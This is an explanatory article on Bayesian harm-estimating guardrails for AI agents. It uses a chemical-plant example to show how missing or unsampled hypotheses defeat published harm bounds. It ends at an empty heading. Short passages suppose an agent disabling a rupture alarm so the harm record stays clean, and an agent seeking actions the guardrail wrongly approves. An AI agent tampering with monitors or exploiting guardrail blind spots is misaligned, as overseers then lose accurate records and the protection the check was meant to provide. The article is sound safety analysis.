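# When a Bayesian harm estimator overlooks the true explanation: hypotheses missing from the model class and hypotheses missed by the sampler

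## What a Bayesian harm estimator computes and two ways it can lose the true explanation

A Bayesian harm estimator outputs the probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm. It starts from a set of rival explanations of the available data, computes how probable each one is given the data, and combines their predictions about the action. It is mainly intended as a guardrail on another AI system. When that system proposes an action, the estimator computes the probability of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the probability is too high.

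Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has developed the idea with co-authors since 2024. Much of the work now happens at LawZero, an organisation he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

The estimator considers many explanations because data rarely single one out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions of harm works well if the correct member agrees with the majority. If only the correct member predicts disaster, the average may still be low, so some versions of the estimator instead use the plausible theory that predicts the most harm.

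### From rival theories to one number

A hypothesis, or theory, is a full probabilistic account of how the data arise, from which one can in principle compute the probability of any set of observations. The theory also assigns a probability to harm, which is a yes-or-no event. If a safety rule is ambiguous, different theories can include different interpretations of it. The model class is the set of theories with prior probability above zero.

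The prior is the probability of a theory before the data come in. Bengio and his co-authors favour a prior that rewards brevity: each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and then rescales the products so that they sum to one:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every theory in the class)

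The exact posterior is the set of probabilities that this rule gives when no computational error creeps in. To get a harm probability, the estimator averages over it:

P(harm | action, data) = the sum, over every theory, of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

To see how the rule works, suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a storage tank. The data are a series of odd pressure readings. Theory A is that a noisy sensor caused them, theory B that a sticking valve did, and theory C that a crack in the tank wall did. The harm is a rupture of the tank. Theory C is true, but nobody at the plant knows it.

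| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Exact posterior | Probability of harm | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (noisy sensor) | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.000600 | 0.603 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| B (sticking valve) | 0.39 | 0.0005 | 0.000195 | 0.196 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| C (cracked wall) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.000200 | 0.201 | 0.9 | 18.1% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.000995 | 1 | | 19.1% |

Cracks are rare, so C starts at one chance in a hundred. But the readings are twenty times as probable under C as under A, which raises C to about one chance in five. A is still three times as probable as C, so a system that kept only the most probable theory would report A's estimate of 1% and let the pressure rise. The averaged estimate is 19.1%, and almost all of it comes from C, even though C is probably false by the estimator's own calculation.

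The guardrail then compares the estimate with a rejection threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it blocks the action. People set the threshold by deciding how much risk to tolerate, and small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent taking 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of disaster, has a 93% chance of disaster overall. They tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine that explodes when a payout exceeds a limit. The guardrail that averages over theories prevented every explosion at strict thresholds but allowed many at loose ones.

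The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly different guardrail, which measures how much an output would raise the log-odds of harm compared with giving no output. The harm probability still comes from a posterior over theories, so the comparison also omits any theory that drops out of the posterior.

### Why a trained network stands in for the sum

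Anyone can do the sum by hand for three theories. Bengio and his co-authors have in mind vastly larger classes, which include causal models of any length written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. There are about 10^30 strings of exactly 100 bits, and a serious theory would be far longer than that.

Computing prior times likelihood for one theory may be feasible. The harder part is the divisor, which sums that product over every theory in the class. Computing the likelihood of a single theory can also require a sum over the possible values of everything the theory mentions that nobody observed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses wet grass as an example. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is when it rains, but inferring the probability of rain from wet grass requires considering everything else that could have wetted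 it, including sprinklers left on.

The usual workaround is to sample. If a procedure can draw theories with the right frequencies, we can draw a thousand of them and average their harm probabilities without computing the divisor. In the tank example, about 200 of the draws would be C, and the average would usually be within one or two percentage points of 19.1%.

Getting the frequencies right is hard. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the traditional method, moves from theory to theory by small random changes. When the good theories are far apart with only bad ones in between, the chain can take exponentially long to move between them, and each new problem needs a new chain. Amortized inference does most of the computation at the start. Developers train a neural network once, which takes a lot of computation, and the network can then produce approximate posterior samples or probabilities for many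 later queries with little more.

A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, is a network of this kind that builds an object one piece at a time and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given reward. In the drug-discovery work described in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023), the pieces are fragments of molecules and the reward reflects how well the finished molecule binds to a target protein. For a posterior, the pieces are parts of a theory and the reward is prior times likelihood. The troublesome divisor is then the total reward, which the network learns to estimate during training. Training adjusts this estimate and the building probabilities until, for each object, probability times total equals reward. Bengio and colleagues proposed such samplers in 2025 for what they call a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic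 system that explains observations and gives probabilities for answers to questions, without goals to pursue in the world. They worry that ordinary training can settle on a single explanation that fits the data when an equally good one predicts catastrophe. A GFlowNet's loss is zero for every possible object only when the network reproduces the entire posterior, so in principle more computation brings the network closer to the right answer even if the data stay the same.

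The proposal goes well beyond what researchers have tested. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that these methods had been tried only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to write out. Their formal account of July 2026 allows any training objective whose unique minimum is the exact posterior, so GFlowNets are not essential. With any such objective, a network that has not reached the minimum can leave theories out.

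### Two failures with the same output

Suppose the plant's sampler never draws C. Perhaps training never happened to build a theory with a crack in it, so the network never learned that such theories earn a high reward. The sampler then draws A and B in proportion to their rewards, about 75.5% and 24.5% of the time. The average harm probability is

0.755 × 0.01 + 0.245 × 0.02 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. This is well below the 5% threshold, so the guardrail lets the agent raise the pressure in a tank that will then rupture with probability 0.9. C is here a missed hypothesis: it has substantial exact posterior probability, and the sampler produces it almost never or not at all.

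Suppose instead that the sampler is perfect, but the people who set up the model class thought only of sensors and valves, so C has a prior of zero. The priors of A and B become 0.606 and 0.394, since they must now sum to one, but their ratio is unchanged, and so is the ratio of their posteriors. The exact posterior is again 0.755 and 0.245, and the harm estimate is again 1.2%. This is called misspecification, which means that the process that generated the data is not in the model class. The opposite assumption, that the true process is in the class with a prior above zero, is called realizability.

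The two failures produce the same estimate to the last decimal place, so an operator can't tell from the output which one occurred. The sampled theories don't help, because they are A and B in the same proportions either way. The training error can also be zero in both cases. With C in the class, a GFlowNet that only builds A and B can match both their rewards exactly by learning a total of 0.000795, although the correct total is 0.000995. With C outside the class, the priors of A and B are slightly higher, and the total that matches their rewards, about 0.000803, is also the correct one. The missing 0.000200 in the first case would be detected only if something led the network to build C and compare its reward with the probability the network gives it.

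Bengio made a similar point in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which sorts the errors of such networks by how dangerous they are. If a network wrongly treats a bad theory as plausible, the guardrail may become too cautious, which is a nuisance. Further tuning and safety margins can address slightly inaccurate probabilities. The serious danger is that the network gives almost no weight to a highly probable theory, because drawing more samples from that network will not turn up the theory.

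This differs from an unlucky run of draws. A correct sampler would miss C in 20 draws about 1% of the time, and in 100 draws about twice in ten billion attempts. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for a hundred draws without C. But this calculation requires already knowing that C exists and should get a fifth of the draws.

In practice, the two failures differ in how they respond to more computation. If C is in the class, longer training, or training designed to explore unfamiliar theories, may find it. The reward of 0.000200 then raises C towards its proper share, and the estimate climbs back towards 19.1%. If C is not in the class, the same effort brings the estimate closer to 1.2%, because that is the exact answer for a class without C. Using the most alarming theory instead of the average would not protect the plant in either case, because without C the highest remaining estimate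 is B's 2%.

### When the true theory is present but carries too little weight

An estimator with neither fault can also give a low estimate. Bengio and colleagues note that the exact posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, insufficient data or a bad prior, while limited computation affects how well the network approximates it. Insufficient data and a bad prior are easy to confuse with the failures above because they also leave the true theory, C, with almost no influence. In these two cases, however, C is in the model class, and the sampler is right to draw it rarely because its posterior probability is low.

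Even when the estimator calculates correctly, it can give a low harm probability because it doesn't yet have enough evidence against the tank. Before any readings come in, it has only the priors, and the average harm probability is 2.3%. A shorter run of readings, with a third as much evidence, raises it to 3.9%. The guardrail allows the action in both cases.

Suppose instead that theories of cracks take longer to describe, so C needs ten more bits than before. Under a prior that halves with every bit, C's prior falls by a factor of 1,024, from 1% to about 0.001%. The full set of readings now raises C's posterior to only 0.02%, and the harm estimate is 1.3%. An operator would struggle to distinguish this from the 1.2% given by an estimator without C.

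More data can reveal the difference. Suppose the plant collects further runs of readings, each as informative as the original one. With the ten-bit handicap, the estimate rises to 1.6% after two runs in total and to 10.5% after three, which is enough to block the action. If C is outside the class, or is in the class but the sampler keeps missing it, the estimate falls towards A's 1%, because A explains the readings better than B does.

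This works only if the theories assign different probabilities to the new data. If a crack and a noisy sensor produced the same readings with the same probabilities, the odds of C against A would stay at their prior value however much data the plant recorded. Jain and colleagues give a standard case from causal inference: when two quantities are correlated, passive observation cannot in general establish which one causes the other, and the two accounts can have very different implications for an intervention. Someone has to run an experiment to tell them apart. At the plant that might mean an ultrasound scan of the tank wall, but there would be little reason to order one if no theory under consideration involved a crack.

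## What the published harm guarantees assume about the model class and the sampler

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives harm bounds for an estimator whose data do not yet identify the true theory. Bengio and colleagues replace the average over theories with a single plausible but cautious theory, and prove that, under certain conditions, the harm probability under this theory is at least as high as under the true one. A guardrail can then approve an action if its harm probability is low enough even under the cautious theory.

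The two conditions that matter most here are that the true theory is in the model class with a prior above zero, and that whoever applies the bound has the exact posterior. Bengio describes the first as "assuming a sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. A co-author who introduced the work of Bengio and colleagues on an online forum wrote that it assumes access to a Bayesian oracle, which supplies both the posterior and the harm probabilities, and agreed that obtaining one is the hard part.

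### The bound for independent data

The simpler bound covers independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, which means that each observation is drawn independently from the same distribution. Pressure readings taken at random times from an undisturbed tank would roughly qualify.

Bengio and colleagues start from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. If the model class is countable, no two theories in it make identical predictions about the data, and the true theory has a prior probability above zero, then the posterior probability of the true theory tends to one as observations accumulate. From some point on, it therefore stays higher than the posterior probability of any other theory.

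At the plant, the first run of readings multiplies the odds of theory C (the cracked wall) against theory A (the noisy sensor) by 20, from 1:60 to 1:3. A second, equally informative run raises them to nearly 7:1. In general, the log odds of the true theory against a rival rise on average by a fixed amount with each observation. That amount, the relative entropy, measures how much the rival's predictions differ from the true theory's.

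To choose the cautious theory, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and takes the theory with the largest product. Write h for a theory's harm probability. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

P(true | data) × h(cautious) ≥ P(cautious | data) × h(cautious) ≥ P(true | data) × h(true)

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the right-hand inequality holds because no theory has a larger product than the cautious one. Dividing by P(true | data) gives h(cautious) ≥ h(true), which is the bound.

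After one run of readings, the products are 0.006 for A, 0.004 for B (the sticking valve) and 0.181 for C. The rule picks C and reports 0.9. The theorem does not yet guarantee this result, because A still has the highest posterior. If C needs the ten extra bits from the earlier example, its product after one run is only 0.0002. The rule then picks A and reports 0.01, far below the true 0.9. More data would correct the mistake, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough. Nobody at the plant can check whether the true theory has the highest posterior yet, since that would require knowing which theory is true.

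### The bound for data that an agent influences

An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its actions change what it observes next. For this setting, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that holds even if the true theory isn't the most probable one, as long as its posterior probability doesn't fall too far below those of the other theories.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. At the plant this is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 before any readings come in. Suppose the next reading may or may not show a spike. C gives a spike a probability of 0.8, while A and B each give it 0.1. A spike raises C's posterior to 7.5%, so the inverse falls to 13.4. The absence of a spike lowers C's posterior to 0.22%, and the inverse rises to 446.5. If C is true, the expected inverse is

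0.8 × 13.4 + 0.2 × 446.5 ≈ 100

which is where it started.

The same thing happens with any numbers. Each observation multiplies the inverse by a ratio. The numerator is the average probability that the theories gave the observation, weighted by their current posteriors, and the denominator is the probability that the true theory gave it. Taking the expectation under the true theory multiplies each ratio by its denominator, which leaves only the numerators. These add up to one over all possible observations, or to less than one if the true theory rules some observations out, so the expected inverse never rises. Probabilists call a process with this property a supermartingale.

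If a process of this kind also stays above zero, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If a share that costs 100 today had more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 2,000, an investor could profit on average by buying it and waiting for that price, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise in expectation.

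An inverse of 2,000 corresponds to a posterior of 0.0005, which is 5% of C's prior. If C is true, then with probability at least 95% its posterior never falls below that value, however long the plant runs. More generally, for any δ between 0 and 1, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guardrail can therefore keep a credible set of theories, wide enough to contain the true one. It ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior and includes each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every step. Whenever the set contains the true theory, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is at least as high as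 the true harm probability.

Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that needs no set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. At the plant, that is 0.181 ÷ 0.0005, or about 362, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

With δ at 5%, the plant needs an α below 0.0005. After one run of readings, all three theories pass easily and the rule reports C's 0.9. The rule can also succeed with the ten-bit handicap, where the average was only 1.3%. C's posterior is then about 0.00025, and δ times its prior is about 0.0000005, so an α below 0.0000005 would keep C in the set. But if the plant had left α just below 0.0005, the rule would have dropped C and reported B's 0.02.

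The right α thus depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit of length, a true theory that is 100 bits longer requires an α about 10^30 times smaller. As α shrinks, the set can include more theories, and a single far-fetched one that predicts disaster is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. One idea they mention is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

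They also show that the lower bound on the posterior cannot be improved in general. Suppose a rival theory predicts the first observation with certainty, the true theory gives it probability δ, and the two agree on everything afterwards. That observation occurs with probability δ. If it does, and the true theory's prior was small, its posterior falls to roughly δ times the prior, and no later data can raise it.

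### Where each failure breaks the argument

At the plant, the credible-set rule gives the same wrong answer whether C is outside the model class or the sampler misses it.

| Situation | Prior of C | Highest harm probability in the exact credible set | What the guardrail computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C in the class, and the sampler draws it | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C in the class, but the sampler never draws it | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
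| C outside the class | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The guarantee requires the fraction α to be positive and smaller than δ times the prior of C, so it does not apply if that prior is zero.

The i.i.d. bound also loses its justification when the model class omits the truth, because Doob's theorem requires a positive prior on the truth. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Suppose the model class contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, each with a prior of one half, while the actual coin is fair. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of more than 10^90 to one for one of the biased coins. With more flips, the other coin eventually becomes the more probable one, and the two keep switching places forever.

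If C has its proper prior but the sampler never draws it, the proof remains correct. The highest harm probability in the exact credible set is 0.9, which bounds the true harm probability. But the guardrail searches only the theories the sampler supplies, and the highest harm probability among those is B's 0.02. With the i.i.d. rule, the guardrail would do slightly worse and report A's 0.01, because A's product of posterior and harm probability is larger than B's.

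The cautious rule also needs a better sampler than averaging does. A theory with a posterior of 0.0005 can add at most 0.05 percentage points to an average, but it can determine a maximum. Even a perfect sampler would miss it in about 61% of runs of 1,000 draws. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also leave open how to correct for a learned estimator's errors, including any that the agent proposing the actions might have learned to exploit.

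### When the record of harm can fail

The data can also favour a theory that is wrong about what harm is. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that make the same predictions except about what a harm report means. At the plant, one theory might be that the report shows whether the tank has ruptured, and the other that it shows whether the rupture alarm has gone off.

While the alarm works, the two theories predict the same data, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. If the agent disconnects the alarm and the tank ruptures, the log shows no rupture. Only the alarm theory predicted this, so the rupture theory loses weight, perhaps a lot.

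A credible set offers some protection. If α is small enough, the set very probably contains both theories until the alarm fails. If the rupture theory also treats tampering with the alarm as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. This protection is no longer assured after an attempt succeeds, because only the alarm theory then fits the data. The protection also requires the model class to contain the rupture theory and the sampler to produce it, even though the alarm theory explains every past record just as well.

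### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an exploding slot machine with ten arms. Each arm is described by a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. An arm's average payout is the number of positions at which both its list and a hidden list of the same length have a one. Actual payouts also include random noise. The agent begins by treating all 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally probable.

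The agent picks arms at random but favours those with higher expected payouts, and it updates its posterior after every payout. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if there is an explosion or the guardrail rejects every arm. The payout limit that triggers an explosion is close to the average payout expected from the best arm, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety.

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at a range of rejection thresholds. One averages over the posterior, one uses the i.i.d. rule, and one uses the credible set. The fourth is a "cheating" guardrail that uses the harm probability under the true hidden list. Even this one allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because permitted risks add up over the episode.

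The credible-set guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the set contains few theories, so the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the machine often exploded. The agent earned more this way up to a point, but at the 10% threshold the machine exploded early enough to start reducing the agent's reward. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and both explosions and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The i.i.d. rule was about as conservative as the credible-set rule with a low α, even though the data in this game are not i.i.d.

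Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. Once α exceeds about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In separate runs with no guardrail in force, larger values of α still gave estimates at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. That high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

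The experiment tests the decision rules when the rest of the system works perfectly. The hidden list is always one of the 1,024 candidates, so the truth is never outside the model class. The experiment also calculates the posterior exactly by going through every candidate, so there is no sampler to miss one. The researchers could have studied misspecification by deleting the hidden list from the candidates before each episode, and a missed hypothesis by replacing the exact calculation with a trained sampler that skips the hidden list.

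### The 2026 guarantee and its yardstick

The guarantee in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concerns how the estimator itself is trained. Bengio and colleagues describe a network, the Predictor, that takes a question and a context and is trained to return the exact posterior probability. They assume the model class contains at least one correct causal model, on the grounds that language, mathematics and code can express any known scientific theory.

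They also use the exact posterior to measure safety. It gives the probability of a specified harm if a Predictor is deployed behind a guardrail, and the probability if a system that never answers is deployed instead. A Predictor is dangerous if the whole deployment raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a limit that people have set.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

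Bengio and colleagues' main reason is that the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this calculation as an illustration of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

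A single error is enough to rupture the tank, so on the same illustrative figure, 1% of Predictors would let it rupture. Errors are also far from independent when one missing theory causes them all. A Predictor that never considers cracks will underestimate the danger to every cracked tank, even though nothing in it aims at that result. If such a Predictor counts as dangerous, the theorem alone gives no reason to think it is rare. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from a lack of data or computation. They also acknowledge that they have not formally shown that dangerous Predictors are rare in any specific scenario.

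### Accuracy and guardrail adequacy

A simpler result in the paper's appendix applies only as computation grows without bound. As the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, deployment under its guardrail approaches deployment under a guardrail that uses the exact posterior. If the exact-posterior guardrail keeps the added risk within the limit, the trained one eventually does too. One must still show that the Predictor is accurate and that the exact posterior is adequate as a guardrail.

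A missed hypothesis is a failure of accuracy. The Predictor can average its answers over possible explanations proposed by another network, the Explainer. If the Explainer never proposes a crack, the Predictor may output 1.2% when the exact posterior gives 19.1%. One design requirement would help when a query includes somebody's claim, because the Explainer must then consider whether the claim is true. An inspector's note about a crack would therefore bring the crack into the calculation. Without a note, the Explainer has to propose the crack unaided.

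Guardrail adequacy means that a guardrail with the exact posterior keeps the total added risk of a deployment within the limit. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this. If the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and 50 such increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 150. That would raise the probability of a harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the answers and leave the details to future work. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which would be wrong if, for example, a tank urgently needed venting.

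The formal test of adequacy cannot detect a theory that is missing from the model class, because it measures the added risk with the exact posterior. If C is outside the class, that posterior puts the probability of a rupture at 1.2%. The plant could pass the test with a perfectly accurate Predictor and a tank that will rupture with probability 0.9. Only the separate assumption that the class contains a correct model excludes this case.

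Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the exact posterior. They write that their theorems do not settle whether that posterior captures the relevant hazards. Their explanation focuses on whether a finite dataset contains enough information about a hazard. In 2024 Bengio had presented it as good news that such estimators converge with more computation and do not need unlimited data. This helps accuracy, but extra computation does not supply missing evidence about the tank.

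### Epistemic caution

For a guardrail, the most worrying errors are those in which the Predictor is confident and the exact posterior is not. Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution in terms of such errors. Choose a margin ρ between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a query in either of two cases:

- its answer is below ρ/2, but the exact posterior probability is above ρ;
- its answer is above 1 − ρ/2, but the exact posterior probability is below 1 − ρ.

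The Predictor is epistemically cautious at level ρ if the share of deployment queries on which it fails tends to zero as training computation grows.

Suppose ρ = 0.1 and the answer to the question about the tank is 1.2%. If the sampler missed C, this answer fails, because 1.2% is below 5% and the exact answer, 19.1%, is above 10%. If C is outside the class, the exact answer is also 1.2%, so the same answer passes.

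In the proof that the Predictor becomes cautious, every failure involves an error larger than ρ/2, so failures become rare if large errors do. Bengio and colleagues assume that large errors become rare in deployment and do not derive this from a particular training method.

The definition also concerns the share of queries, and even a tiny share can include an important query. A guardrail that fails on one query in 100,000 will fail about ten times in a million queries. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor may still be overconfident about rare queries after any finite amount of training, and they compare this to an established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will wrongly approve could make those rare queries common. The paper does not cover queries designed to mislead the Predictor, the safety of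 agents built on top of it, or deployments in which several Predictors interact.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the related problem of getting a network to report what it has worked out internally. Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves this problem, because a network may hold information that it never expresses in language. The definition of caution compares only the Predictor's answers with the exact posterior, so a network can satisfy the definition without expressing that information.

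## Deciding whether the truth can be in the model class: M-closed, M-complete and M-open

The harm guarantees require the model class to contain the true theory, and people have to judge whether it does from what they know about the system that produces the data. Statisticians' vocabulary for this judgment comes from a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. *Bayesian Theory* sorts model comparison problems into three kinds, according to how the truth relates to the list of models, M. Here, M is the model class.

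Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the definitions as follows:

- In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is.
- In an M-complete problem, the true model exists but is not on the list. People still use the list because its models are easier to compute with or to explain than the model they actually believe, which statisticians call the belief model.
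- In an M-open problem, people know that the true model is not on the list, and they cannot write it down. It may be too difficult, or they may lack the time, the expertise or the computing power.

M-closed is thus another name for realizability, and the other two are kinds of misspecification.

Vehtari and Ojanen's 2012 survey of Bayesian prediction methods treats M-closed, M-complete and M-open as views that a person can take of a problem. Someone can be wrong to take the M-closed view, and can take it without noticing. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, point out that software for averaging over models typically starts from a neutral prior over the listed models, assuming that one of them is true.

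### Disputed definitions

There is little dispute about M-closed, but *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (Zulj, Jin and Magnusson, 2024) notes that statisticians do not entirely agree on M-complete and M-open. They mainly disagree about whether an M-open problem has a true model. Bernardo and Smith held that it does, according to *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016). Le and Clarke instead call a problem M-open only if nobody can conceive of a true model, partly to keep M-complete and M-open from overlapping.

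Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, illustrate the stricter sense with the collected works of Shakespeare, read as a sequence of letters. A program could predict the next letter from the earlier ones better than chance, but they think it makes no sense to model the mechanism that produced the plays. Others use the terms more loosely. Vehtari and Ojanen write "M-completed" and require only a rich model that gives the best available description of future data, whether or not it is true. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, uses only two classes, M-closed and M-open, and puts everything that is not M-closed in the second.

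The original definitions suit a harm estimator better than the stricter ones, because the guarantees bound the probability of harm under the true theory and would have nothing to bound if there were no true theory. In both M-complete and M-open problems, the true process is outside the class. From here on, such a problem is M-complete if somebody can write down a fuller account that they believe and can calculate with it at least occasionally, and M-open if nobody can. A problem is therefore M-open if people can imagine a fuller account but can't write it down, because nobody can compare an estimator with such an account.

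### What a probability on a model can mean

In an M-closed problem, a model's prior probability is a degree of belief that the model is the true one. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) explains that the posterior probability is the probability that the model is true given the data, the priors and the assumption that one of the listed models is true. With theory C (the cracked wall) removed at the chemical plant, theory A has a posterior of 75.5%, which is the probability that a noisy sensor is the cause, given that the cause is either a sensor or a valve.

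*Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) frames the same point as a decision. If you earn one point for naming the true model and nothing otherwise, a model's posterior probability is the number of points you can expect from naming it. If the true model is not in the model class, naming any model in the class earns zero.

One objection is that if we know every model on the list is false, each should have probability zero, but the probabilities must add up to one. According to Zulj and colleagues, Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen argued that prior model probabilities are not reasonable outside the M-closed case. *Information vs. Uncertainty as the Foundation for a Science of Environmental Modeling* (2017) similarly objects that Bayesian inference requires truth-values for environmental models that everyone knows are approximations.

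One reply is to change what a model's probability means. Steel prefers to treat the prior as beliefs about which models would be "useful proxies for" the true process. A more precise option is to define a model's probability as the probability that it is the closest model on the list to the truth. Barring ties, exactly one model is the closest, so these probabilities can add up to one even if every model is false.

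This interpretation makes sense of the prior but does not justify the update. Bayes' rule multiplies A's prior by the probability of the readings if A is true. The new interpretation needs the probability of the readings if A is merely the closest theory on the list, which A does not provide. With enough data the posterior usually settles on the closest model, but 75.5% is not the probability that A is the closest. Closeness also measures how well a theory predicts the data, not the harm. Without C, A is the closest theory to the truth about the pressure readings, yet its probability of a rupture is 90 times too low. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that a false model's effect on the quantity of interest can be anything from nil to profound, and concludes that models need checks from outside the Bayesian calculation.

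The other reply is to stop treating the numbers as beliefs about what is true. In *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, Clyde and Iversen (2013) treat models as actions to choose among, not as possible states of the world. A model's weight is then how heavily to rely on its predictions. Le and Clarke call a prior of this sort a "pseudo-belief".

Such weights need not be probabilities. Le and Clarke give an example in which an outcome is the sum of two unrelated influences, and one model includes only the first influence and the other only the second. If the weights must add up to one, the best choice is one half each, and the combined prediction is half as large as it should be. Giving each model a weight of one corrects the prediction.

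Treating models as actions is coherent, but a harm estimator's output is then not automatically a probability of harm, which is what the guardrail's 5% threshold is meant for. A weighted forecast can be called a probability of harm only if its record supports it, for instance if about 5% of the actions it rates at 5% cause harm. The credible-set guarantee also doesn't apply, because it requires a prior probability on the true theory, and a weight on an action is not a prior probability.

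### How to evaluate an estimator under each framing

Under the M-closed view, the average over the posterior is the right forecast of future data if the priors are also right. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) simulated data in which 15 of 100 variables mattered and tried ten ways of choosing a single smaller model. None predicted better than the average over models. The true model was on the list of candidate models in that simulation, but Vehtari and Ojanen note that averaging often predicts well even when nobody believes the list is complete. That is somewhat reassuring for ordinary predictions, but averaging does not help with a harm that only an unlisted theory predicts.

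In an M-complete problem, people can use the belief model as a reference and score each candidate by how well it predicts outcomes distributed according to that model. Piironen and Vehtari point out that these scores are biased because the reference model also differs from the true process. Yao adds that a useful reference model is hard to build, and that anyone who has one probably does not need to average over models. A harm estimator may still need to average if its reference model is too slow to run on every query.

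Under the M-open view, the remaining option is to score models on held-out data. Analysts set some observations aside, fit the models to the rest and check how well they predict what was set aside. Stacking uses such scores to choose the weights for averaging the models. Held-out scoring needs few assumptions because it uses real observations in place of a description of the true process, which nobody can give. However, the scores are noisy, and Piironen and Vehtari found that when data are scarce, picking the best-scoring of many candidate models can yield a poor one.

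Held-out scoring is weak for harms that have never happened. Suppose the plant has records of 1,000 past pressure increases, none of which ended in a rupture. An estimator that always gives 0% gets a perfect score on these records, and one that always gives 1% does slightly worse. If the true chance of a rupture is one in 10,000 per increase, 1,000 increases will pass without a rupture about 90% of the time. Vehtari and Ojanen describe the underlying problem, which is that a limited sample represents only some of the possible outcomes, and a rare outcome that does appear in it can change the estimate greatly. Under the usual logarithmic score, a single rupture would reverse the ranking, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite.

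The clean record is still evidence about the average rupture rate. If that rate were above 0.3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no ruptures in 1,000 increases. But the average covers only the tanks in the record, and the next tank may be the first with a crack. A working guardrail also limits the record, because it blocks the actions it rates as dangerous, so nobody observes their outcomes. Held-out scoring can compare theories on pressure readings, which are plentiful, but it cannot check the probability of rupture that each theory assigns given those readings.

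### Four estimators

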